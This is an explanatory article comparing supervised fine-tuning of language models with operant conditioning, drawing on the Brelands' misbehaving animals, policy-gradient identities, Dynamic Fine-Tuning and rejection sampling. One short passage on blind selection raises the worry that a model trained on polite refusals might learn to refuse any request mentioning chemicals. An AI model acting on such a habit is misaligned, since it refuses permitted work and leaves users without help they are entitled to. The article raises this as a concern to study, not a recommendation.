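# Supervised fine-tuning as imitation learning rather than operant reinforcement

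## Operant conditioning, imitation and how language models are fine-tuned

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model to assign high probability to given target outputs. Each target output is a demonstration that a person or another model has written for the learner to reproduce. Developers use SFT to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it to instill dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act a certain way across situations, such as honesty or readiness to refuse dangerous requests.

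Writers on AI safety sometimes compare fine-tuning a model to conditioning an animal with rewards. Some animals that had learned a trick for food gradually returned to the habits of their species, even though they lost the food by doing so. The comparison raises the concern that a fine-tuned model might also return to habits it acquired earlier from raw text. But a model in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns from an answer it did not write, while a rat in a conditioning experiment is rewarded for pressing a lever itself. How much of the comparison holds depends on what conditioning is and what developers do to a model.

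### Learning from consequences and learning from others

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behavior change how often the learner produces it. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on dogs, describes behavior as something that "operates" on the environment, with the resulting change feeding back to the animal. A consequence that makes the behavior more frequent is reinforcement, and one that makes it less frequent is punishment. Psychologists call either one positive when it adds something, such as food or a shock, and negative when it removes something.

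The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in puzzle boxes. A cat that pressed a bar or slid a latch got out and found a morsel of fish. Wasserman (2025) recounts in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* that the general decline in the cats' escape times convinced Thorndike that they were not having sudden insights. He concluded that success stamped the response in, blindly and automatically, and called this the law of effect. B. F. Skinner later built a science of behavior on it, working mostly with rats that pressed levers and pigeons that pecked at lit keys.

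Skinner sharply distinguished operant conditioning from the conditioning that Ivan Pavlov had studied in dogs. In Pavlov's procedure, a signal comes to elicit a response, such as salivation, and the food arrives whatever the dog does. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, write that Skinner believed such conditioning lets new stimuli trigger a response but creates no new responses. They think he underrated Pavlovian conditioning. Operant behavior is emitted, meaning that the learner produces it without a particular stimulus forcing it, and a consequence can then strengthen or weaken it.

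A consequence cannot strengthen a behavior that never occurs, so operant conditioning needs a source of new behavior. Skinner argued that behavior varies by accident and that reinforcement selects among the variations, much as survival selects among mutations. Trainers who do not want to wait for the right behavior to appear by chance use shaping. They reinforce a rough approximation of the behavior, then closer ones, until the animal does the whole thing.

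Shaping can be slow, and it depends on what the animal happens to do. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes an experiment with two sheep, Fauna and Forrest, that often moved away from their trainer. The researchers first reinforced moving toward the trainer, then standing within 3 meters, then within 1.5 meters. Fauna met the first requirement on 90% of trials. Forrest occasionally followed her, but in two of the first three sessions he spent most trials neither facing the trainer nor approaching, so the trainer had little to reinforce.

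Animals and people also learn behaviors by watching others, without first performing the behavior or being rewarded for it. This is called observational learning, and Albert Bandura's experiments with children made it a standard topic in psychology. A child who has watched an adult open a latched box may open it on the first try, before any consequence could have strengthened the child's own latch-opening.

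### The Brelands' misbehaving animals

Keller and Marian Breland ran Animal Behavior Enterprises, a business in Hot Springs, Arkansas, that trained animals for zoos, fairs, shop displays and television commercials. They conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and their first report on the work was entirely optimistic. A decade later, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described what had gone wrong.

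One failure involved a raccoon that was supposed to put coins in a metal box. The Brelands first rewarded it with food for picking up a single coin, which was easy. When they added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing never earned food and even delayed it, but it grew worse over time. The Brelands gave up the planned display of a raccoon saving money in a piggy bank.

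At first, each of the Brelands' pigs would pick up a large wooden coin, carry it several feet to a bank, run back for the next one, and collect its food after four or five. But over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down. It would drop the coin on the way, root it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air, and root it some more. The Brelands suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the rooting got stronger. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

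In another case, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide so that it dropped out to a customer. Most of them managed it, but a good 20% began to grab the capsules, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor, for no reward. These birds had pecked properly while the Brelands were using stationary capsules, and the trouble almost always started after the capsules began to roll.

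The Brelands named this pattern instinctive drift, in which an animal's species-typical behavior gradually replaces a conditioned response. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may strip the shell from a crayfish. Pigs root for food, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands summarized the principle as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior," but their fuller statement limits it to cases where an animal has strong instinctive behaviors "in the area of the conditioned response", as when it must handle a small object to get food. From this they concluded that three assumptions of conditioning theory were false: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response about equally well to any stimulus.

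Drift differs from extinction, in which a learned behavior fades after reinforcement stops. The raccoon and the pigs drifted even though doing what they had learned would still have brought them food at once. That is why the Brelands saw the drift as a failure of the theory, whereas extinction would have confirmed it.

The paper's evidence is vivid but thin. It consists of a few pages of anecdotes that the Brelands say they picked "more or less at random" from their failures. It has no control groups and no count of how many of the 6,000 animals drifted, so it doesn't show how common drift is. It also leaves the mechanism open, though one candidate is the Pavlovian learning that Lewon and Domjan find in every operant procedure. The observation about pigs has at least held up in practice. *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs* reports losing a first device to the pigs and having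 continued trouble with rooting, and it cites the Brelands' article as an early warning.

### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, fragments of legislative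 news and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

SFT usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. They typically mask the prompts so the model learns to predict only the responses. The main difference from pretraining is the data. Lambert describes the stage as "imitating preselected examples" and adds that it pushes the model toward particular text, one token at a time.

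Reward training instead scores the model's own outputs and uses the scores to update it. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Developers use those judgments to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. Unlike SFT on chosen demonstrations, this procedure can also mark an output as bad. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model.

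The usual order is pretraining, then SFT, then reward training. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022, using roughly 10,000 demonstrations, a reward model that drew on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also put demonstrations first but used about a million, most of them written by other models. It then trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

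More recent recipes combine SFT and reinforcement learning in more complicated ways. By Lambert's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its R1 model a first round of SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier model, R1-Zero, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. Large-scale reinforcement learning followed. DeepSeek then sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, and used them in a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples before a last round of reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reward training, and then use the specialists to teach a single final model. So a finished assistant is rarely trained by SFT alone, and the demonstrations used in SFT sometimes come from a model closely related to the one being trained.

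In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, such as a thermostat's rule of switching the heater on below 70°F. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Training is on-policy if it uses outputs sampled from the current model and off-policy if the outputs come from another source. Lambert warns that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from some nearby version of the same model. He calls R1's first batch of demonstrations on-policy, although they are off-policy in the strict sense because R1-Zero produced them.

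SFT on another writer's answers is off-policy. It is also a case of behavior cloning, a form of imitation learning that treats copying an expert's actions as a supervised prediction problem. To clone a driver, an engineer records camera images and the driver's steering, then trains a network to predict the steering from the images. The network never has to drive during training. SFT trains a language model in much the same way, to predict the demonstrator's next token from the text so far.

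### The operant analogy and its four parts

The comparison between conditioning and machine learning is old and has some historical basis. *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) says reinforcement learning "supercharged the simple associative processes of the pigeon brain" to master chess and Go. The comparison is more practical in alignment, the effort to make a model's conduct match what its developers intend. In *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience of conditioning rats and mice asks which techniques might carry over to language models.

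Several of them concern what an animal or model learns from a reward. An animal that gets its treat at the end of a long sequence of actions cannot tell which one earned it, so trainers sound a click or a beep at the moment of the right action. Human raters could similarly mark where a model's reasoning went right or wrong, instead of giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the whole response. A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may have learned to respond to the park, the trainer or the visible cookie more than to the word "sit". Trainers can fix this by varying everything except the word, and the neuroscientist recommends similarly varied settings for fine-tuning.

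The post also recommends starting alignment training very early, before a model's weights have absorbed much else, because young animals learn more reliably than adults and innate behaviors are hard for experience to override. It also warns of extinction, as when a puppy that has learned not to jump up on people starts jumping again because nobody at home enforces the rule. The neuroscientist first assumed that models keep updating their weights in response to individual users, but revised the post after learning that the weights are generally fixed at release. A model with fixed weights cannot unlearn a rule through unrewarded practice, because practice doesn't change the weights.

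Nearly all of these proposals are about RLHF. The post hardly deals with learning from demonstrations, so applying its lessons to SFT extends the analogy beyond the case its author made it for. The one exception is that trainers may show an animal what to do when it has made a mistake and does not know the right response. They say "sit", push the puppy's rear end to the floor, and reward it for sitting, "even though it was you who made it happen." For models, the post suggests that raters pick a better answer from the model's own ten or so most likely alternatives, because the network is already closer to such an answer than to an arbitrary one that a rater might supply. So even a defender of the analogy expects it to matter whether the better answer comes from the learner or the teacher.

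To see what SFT could share with conditioning, it helps to take the analogy apart into four claims:

- Emission: the learner itself produces the behavior that training strengthens.
- Consequence: something follows the behavior, and what follows depends on what the learner did.
- Blind selection: the consequence strengthens the behavior that earned it, whatever the learner's reasons for producing it.
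- Competition: an older repertoire (instinct in the animal, pretraining in the model) competes with what training put in place.

In operant conditioning, by definition, the learner produces a behavior and a consequence follows from it. Reward training arguably meets both conditions, because the model writes an answer and a score that depends on the answer determines the update.

Skinner contributed the idea of blind selection. On his account, as Wasserman explains, the apparent purpose in an action comes from past consequences, not from a prior intention or plan. An act that the Brelands sold as a dancing chicken illustrates this. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds, and gave it food if it did. More than half of the birds they tried scratched at the platform the whole time. The food came anyway because the feeder responded only to the weight on the platform,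 and in a three-hour working day a bird might make over 10,000 scratches that the feeder did not require. The corresponding worry about models is that a rater who approves a polite refusal also approves whatever produced it, which might be a concern about harm or a habit of refusing any request that mentions chemicals.

The Brelands' drift, in which an animal abandons a trick that is still being rewarded, is an example of competition between innate and trained behavior. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* describes how stubborn innate behavior is, and a puppy that goes back to jumping, but it does not discuss drift. Anyone who predicts drift in a fine-tuned model is therefore adding the Brelands' finding to the neuroscientist's analogy. The addition is plausible, because a model, like a pig, already has tendencies before this training begins, and a model's earlier training can be much larger than its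 later training. Lambert's figures for DeepSeek R1 are 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, though the share that goes to later training has grown since.

Some of these four claims can hold without the others. In SFT the demonstrator writes the answer and no score follows it, so the claims about emission and consequence look doubtful. The other two may still apply, because a demonstration of a polite refusal does not reveal the demonstrator's reasons either, and the model has its pretrained repertoire whichever method comes afterward.

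## What one supervised update does and what one reward update does

In SFT, the model doesn't seem to emit behavior or receive consequences for it. But several groups of researchers have shown that an SFT update can take the form of a reward update, and some conclude that SFT is a kind of reinforcement learning. Whether the operant analogy therefore holds depends on what each update computes.

### From a demonstration to a gradient

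Suppose a developer wants a model to decline requests for a stranger's home address. One training example has such a request as the prompt and "I can't share that" as the target. The software feeds the model the prompt and the whole target at once, and at each position the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. After the prompt alone, it may strongly favor "Sure" over "I". It still has to predict what follows "I" at the next position, because the software supplies the target's text regardless of what the model would have written, a method called teacher forcing. The model never has to continue from "Sure" during training, which can leave it poorly prepared to continue from its own mistakes.

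The loss at each position, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target's token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The sum over all positions is −log π(d | x), where x is the prompt, d is the demonstration, and π(d | x) is the probability that the model would write exactly d in response to x. The software then calculates how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights, which is the gradient, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With ∇ for "gradient of", an SFT step moves the weights along

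∇ log π(d | x).

The model's last layer gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An SFT step raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the target token already has a probability of 0.99, its logit therefore barely changes, while an unlikely target token's logit rises a lot.

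### From a sample to a gradient

A reward step starts with only a prompt x. The model samples a response y, and a reward model or other grader gives the response a score r. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the software calculates ∇ log π(y | x), multiplies it by r, and moves the weights in the resulting direction. A score of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative score makes the response less likely.

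Averaged over many samples, these steps follow the gradient of the expected reward, which is why they are called policy gradients. The proof takes two lines. The expected reward is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) × r(y). Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, its gradient is

Σ π(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

which is the average of r × ∇ log π over responses that the model itself samples. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, from r. The average gradient stays the same, but individual steps become less noisy.

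Both kinds of update use the term ∇ log π. SFT computes it on the demonstrator's response and always multiplies it by 1, while reward training computes it on the model's own response and multiplies it by a score.

### Why rare behavior is hard to reinforce

Suppose a model can give only three whole responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the developer wants C. In SFT, a demonstrator supplies C. In reward training, C gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and there is no baseline. The table gives the gradient on the three logits and the probabilities after one step of size 1.

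| Response | Start | SFT gradient | Expected reward gradient | After SFT step | After average reward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.009 | 0.770 | 0.899 |
| B | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.0009 | 0.173 | 0.091 |
| C | 0.01 | +0.99 | +0.0099 | 0.057 | 0.0102 |

The two gradients point in exactly the same direction, but the expected reward gradient is one hundredth as long. One SFT step takes C from 0.01 to about 0.057, and four steps take it to about 0.68. Average reward steps need about fifty just to reach 0.057. (B rises too, although nobody demonstrated it, because the SFT step pushes A's logit down ten times as hard as B's.)

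The factor of one hundred comes from C's starting probability of 0.01. Reward training makes the same update as SFT, (−0.90, −0.09, +0.99), but only when the model samples C, which happens about once in 100 samples. The other 99 samples are A or B, which earn zero reward and change nothing. If C had started at one in a million, the first SFT step would still have multiplied its probability by about six, but a reward learner would have needed a million samples on average to produce C once.

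The sheep trainers had the same problem with Forrest, who rarely approached them. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, call it "gradient starvation". They split the reward gradient for a right-or-wrong task into contributions from correct and wrong samples, using the model's average success rate p as the baseline. Correct samples occur with probability p and get a multiplier of 1 − p, while wrong samples occur with probability 1 − p and get a multiplier of −p. When p is near zero, the model rarely produces correct answers, and the wrong ones carry almost no weight. On this account, SFT replaces the probability of sampling a correct answer with 1, because the dataset always supplies one.

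Drawing several samples per prompt helps only a little. In GRPO, a common form of reward training, the software scores a group of answers against each other, and Wen and colleagues used groups of eight. If C has a probability of 0.01, about 92% of these groups would not contain it. Every answer in them would get the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them. A few demonstrations can make a response common enough for sampling to find, which is a good reason to do SFT before reward training.

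But raising the probability of a demonstrated response does not necessarily teach a skill. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the base model scored 22.0%, the SFT model 24.2%, and the GRPO model 36.2%. The base model already solved about a fifth of these problems, so GRPO had many correct answers to reward. On the much harder AIME 2025 contest, the base and SFT models both scored 0.21%, and the GRPO model scored zero. Demonstrations were easy to supply in both cases, but they did little to improve this model's performance on new problems.

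The same team built a hybrid that separates emission from consequence. It has the model attempt each problem twice, estimates its success rate from the two attempts, and multiplies the SFT update by 1 minus that rate. The model's own behavior has a consequence, since failing leads to a larger update toward the demonstration, but the update never strengthens anything the model wrote. The nearest equivalent in animal training would be pushing the puppy's rear end down more firmly the more often it has failed to sit. On MATH-500, the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 56.4% to 57.4%, whereas plain SFT lowered it to 52.2%.

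### SFT rewritten as a policy gradient

The strongest case for calling SFT reinforcement learning is an algebraic identity. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it in a few steps. They start from the SFT gradient, ∇ log π(d | x), and write it as a sum over every possible response in which all terms except the demonstration's are zero:

Σ 1[y = d] × ∇ log π(y | x).

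Here 1[y = d] equals 1 if y is exactly the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Next they multiply and divide each term by the model's own probability for that response:

Σ π(y | x) × (1[y = d] / π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x).

A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over responses sampled from the model. So the SFT gradient equals the average, over the model's own samples, of

(1 / π(y | x)) × 1[y = d] × ∇ log π(y | x).

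This has the form of a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, and it is weighted by 1 divided by the response's probability. In the three-response example, the model would sample C once in 100 tries and get a reward of 1 with a weight of 100. The rarity and the weight cancel, which leaves the SFT gradient.

The identity is correct, but it proves only that the two updates share a form, not that the model emitted anything or that anyone judged it. The π(y | x) that brings in "the model's own samples" appears only because Wu and colleagues multiplied and divided by it. The result would be just as true if they had used the probabilities of a different model, or of a program that types at random, as long as it had some chance of typing the demonstration. Nobody would then conclude that the program had emitted the behavior that SFT strengthens.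 Wu and colleagues themselves describe the reinforcement-learning reading as "solely" a "theoretical lens".

The model would also almost never receive the imagined reward for a response of realistic length. If a demonstration has 100 tokens and the model predicts each with probability 0.9, it would write the exact text about once in 38,000 tries. A real grader would accept a paraphrase or a different correct solution, but the exact-match reward gives those nothing. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts this dependence on a single path as one of two basic flaws in SFT.

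The other flaw they name is the weight 1/π, which becomes very large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. Both papers say this weight makes gradients explode, which overstates the problem, at least at the logits. In the example the weight was 100, but no entry in the SFT gradient was larger than 0.99, and for a single choice none can exceed 1, however improbable the target is. Such a large weight would make the update very noisy if it were estimated by sampling, but SFT doesn't sample. Because of the weight, SFT pushes hard on improbable tokens, while an average reward update would hardly push on them at all.

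### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues used the identity to design a different training method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). If the trouble with SFT is a weight of 1/π, multiplying the loss by π should remove it. DFT does this for each token and treats π as a constant when calculating the gradient. The change takes one line of code and needs no sampling or scoring. For a target token with probability p, SFT pushes the logit up by 1 − p and DFT by p × (1 − p). DFT therefore pushes hardest on tokens with probability near 0.5 and barely changes the logits of very unlikely ones.

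They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

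SFT sometimes lowered a model's score. On a set of Olympiad problems, it took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.88 down to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. But the gap depends partly on the demonstrations. When Wu and colleagues switched to a dataset of better solutions, SFT brought the same model's average to 29.16 and DFT to 38.19. Gan and colleagues also found a smaller advantage for DFT when they ran both methods on this model. On problems from the AMC 2023 contest, they report 31.25 for SFT and 36.40 for DFT, compared with 18.75 and 38.13 in the original paper. On the Minerva Math benchmark, SFT scored slightly higher than DFT. DFT probably helps with mathematics, but it's uncertain by how much.

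The identity also probably doesn't explain why DFT works. It involves the probability of the whole response, so the correction it implies is multiplying the loss by that probability. In the three-response example, this shrinks the SFT gradient to one hundredth of its length and makes it exactly equal to the expected reward gradient. Wu and colleagues tested this version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and it averaged 15.75, about the same as the untrained model's 15.92. Whole-response probabilities are so small that almost no signal remained. The version that worked weights each token separately, a change they made for numerical stability.

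DFT does badly at teaching facts. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 10,000 medical questions. SFT raised the base model's average on medical tests from 31.38 to 33.37, while DFT lowered it to 29.19. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT weights examples by the model's own confidence, so it "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs".

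That makes DFT a useful test of the operant analogy. The model generates no outputs during DFT and nothing is scored, yet DFT shares a limitation with conditioning, since it mostly strengthens what the learner was already inclined to do. Wu and colleagues also compared the training tokens' probabilities after each method. SFT raised them fairly uniformly, with the largest increases for the least likely tokens. DFT raised some and lowered others, as did several methods that learn from rewards or preferences, though more mildly. Part of the difference between reward training and SFT may therefore come from how reward training weights likely and unlikely tokens, and a developer can copy that weighting without having the model generate anything.

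### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

The claim that Qin and Springenberg (2025) make in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* depends on how datasets are made, so it is less formal than it looks. Usually, a person or another model produces many responses, a filter keeps the good ones, and the learner trains on those. Qin and Springenberg treat the filter as a reward of 1 for each response it keeps and 0 for each one it discards. They then ask how SFT on the kept responses relates to maximizing that reward.

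Let q(y) be the probability that the original source would write y. The learner's expected reward is the average, over the source's responses, of r(y) × π(y)/q(y), where the ratio corrects for the responses coming from the source rather than the learner. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Setting u to this ratio shows that the expected reward is at least the average of r(y) × log π(y), plus a constant that doesn't depend on the learner. When r is 1 for kept responses and 0 for the rest, that average is the SFT objective, up to a scale factor, so raising the SFT objective raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

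The lower bound can be very loose. The inequality is exact only when u is 1, meaning that the learner and the source give a response the same probability. If the demonstrator in the three-response example always writes C, the learner's true expected reward is 0.01, but the bound is 1 + log 0.01, or about −3.6. Rewards in the example can't be negative, so the bound adds no information at this stage.

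Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each demonstration's loss by the ratio of the learner's probability to a reference model's. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses their method as a baseline and follows their settings, keeping this ratio between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report that the method scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 contest, higher than ordinary SFT on the same data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it averaged 30.28 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, close to DFT, and beat DFT on the 7B model. But a tighter bound doesn't guarantee better learning. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT also has a tighter bound than SFT, yet DFT fell below the base model on their medical tests. They trace this to the model moving too far from where it started, and fix it with a KL penalty, which raised the medical average to 42.03.

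This is the argument for treating SFT as reinforcement that comes closest to identifying a real consequence. Someone judged the responses and decided which ones would affect the learner. But they were judging the source's behavior, before the learner's training began. If the source is another writer, nothing depended on what the learner did, so the consequence and emission claims both fail. If the learner itself wrote the judged responses, both claims can hold, even though the loss function is the same. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining SFT in the usual sense as the case where every reward is +1 and the data source is fixed and independent of the model.

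### Implicit rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make an expert's choices sensible. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that, under certain assumptions, SFT does the same. They treat each logit as a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from choosing that token. Softmax then makes a token's log-probability equal to its Q-value minus a value for the text so far. When SFT raises the log-probability of the demonstrator's tokens, it therefore also finds Q-values under which those tokens look like good choices.

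Li and colleagues then extract a reward for each token. The reward is the token's log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through training. In one test, they altered a correct solution to an overtime-pay problem so that it multiplied the hourly rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit got a low reward. They also used these rewards for a round of reward training on answers the model sampled itself, and the resulting model consistently beat the SFT model on instruction-following benchmarks.

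Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, use a different derivation to reach a similar result: SFT fits the same kind of implicit reward as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They start from an objective with a KL penalty, but in ordinary SFT that penalty becomes a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. They compensated with a smaller learning rate in SFT, and after later DPO training one model's win rate on a benchmark rose from 15.6% to 21.5%.

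These results are useful, but an implicit reward is not a consequence in the operant sense. A consequence in conditioning causes the change in behavior, whereas in SFT the demonstration changes the probabilities, and a researcher can afterward calculate a reward that would fit them. Such a reward exists even for a model that has had no fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues assume that the starting model is already optimal for some initial reward. Someone could likewise attribute to a thermostat a reward for keeping a room at 70°F, though no one has ever rewarded it. Li and colleagues' second round of training does involve both emission and consequence, because the model produces the text and a score for that text sets the update. But the team added this sampling and scoring after SFT.

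### Turner on what reward does

The gap between SFT and reward training might also be small because reward does less than people suppose. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) describes a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Turner argues that each press only makes certain actions, such as picking up trash, more likely in certain situations. He thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as specifying what the robot should value, or to expect, as many people would, that the robot will come to want button presses for their own sake. In his words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He adds that the loss signals used in other kinds of training reshape a network in a similar way.

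In his original post, Turner claimed that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that claim as untrue in general, and he later limited the post to methods like REINFORCE that don't plan ahead with a model of their environment. Under his later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one commenter describes rewards as the weights in a weighted sum of gradients. Another objects that most current algorithms instead use an estimate of how an action affects the sum of future rewards as the weight. The objection matters for SFT because such a weight depends on how the learner usually performs, while the weight on a demonstration is always 1.

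For a single update, though, Turner's view fits the mathematics well. If the model in the three-response example writes C and earns a reward of 1, its weights change exactly as they would if a demonstrator had supplied C. Nobody could tell from the new weights who wrote the response or whether anyone approved of it. Emitting a response therefore does not in itself strengthen it in a language model. Emission matters because it determines which responses the model learns from, and a model that samples its own responses will mostly learn from ones that were already likely.

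## Whose outputs the model is trained on

The term "supervised fine-tuning" specifies a loss function but not where the targets come from. A developer can run the same code on answers written by hired writers, by another model, or by the model itself earlier in training. Training on a hired writer's answers is imitation, but a model trained on its own answers isn't imitating anyone else. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore sorts training methods mainly by who produced the text the model learns from, and only secondarily by the kind of training signal.

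### From someone else's answers to the model's own

Some training answers are written by people, such as the roughly 10,000 demonstrations used for InstructGPT. Others are written by other, often stronger models, such as most of the million used for Tülu 3. In terms of operant conditioning, the two kinds are the same because the learner produces neither, but they can differ in how likely the learner was to write them itself.

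A developer can also have the model rewrite someone else's answer. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start from an expert's solution. They repeatedly cut the current draft at a random point and have the model finish it in its own words, with the expert's solution in view. A probabilistic rule then keeps either the new draft or the old one, favoring text the model would likely have written without seeing the solution. After many rounds, the draft should still reach the expert's answer but read more like the model's own work. The model has written this text, but with the expert's solution as a guide. The rule keeps a draft for being typical of the model, so being kept isn't a consequence in the operant sense.

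Rejection sampling is at the other end. The model answers each prompt several times, a grader checks the answers, and the developer discards the failures and runs SFT on the rest. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, but the procedure fits the description of operant conditioning because the learner emits the behavior, the grader's verdict depends on what the learner did, and only approved behavior becomes more frequent. The selection can also reinforce errors that the grader doesn't check for. A grader that checks only the final number in a mathematics problem will approve a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, and SFT will then strengthen both mistakes.

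If the developer samples new answers for every update, rejection sampling is the same as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, except for step size. It also gives the model targets that are as close as possible to its existing behavior. In the earlier example, the model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the grader accepts both B and C, filtering out A leaves B at 0.90 and C at 0.10, so the model still prefers B to C by nine to one. Training on a demonstrator who always writes C would reverse that preference, even though the grader would accept that data too.

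KL divergence makes this precise. Let p be the model's distribution, p(S) the total probability it gives to acceptable responses (0.10 here), and p_S the distribution that remains after filtering. For any distribution q that contains only acceptable responses,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the middle term is zero only when q is p_S. The filtered answers therefore have the smallest possible divergence from the model, 2.30, while the demonstrator's have 4.61. If C were the only acceptable response, filtering and demonstration would give the model identical targets, so filtering has an advantage only when a task has several good answers, as most writing tasks do.

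Preference optimization on fixed pairs, as in DPO, is harder to classify. Somebody has judged the answers in each pair, and the update can make one of them less likely because it was judged bad. But developers usually collect the pairs before training, and the learner produces no answers while it trains. If methods are grouped by who wrote the training outputs, DPO on other models' answers belongs with SFT on other models' answers. Zhao and colleagues class the fixed-pair form as off-policy, and they place versions that gather new preferences during training closer to learning from the model's own outputs.

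### Own outputs or negative examples

In reward training, unlike ordinary SFT, the model usually learns from its own outputs and is penalized for bad ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated these two differences while trying to explain forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

They first compared SFT and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. With gentler training, a model forgets less but also learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached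 similar scores only when old abilities declined, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. The SFT runs imitated stronger models, since DeepSeek R1 had written the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers.

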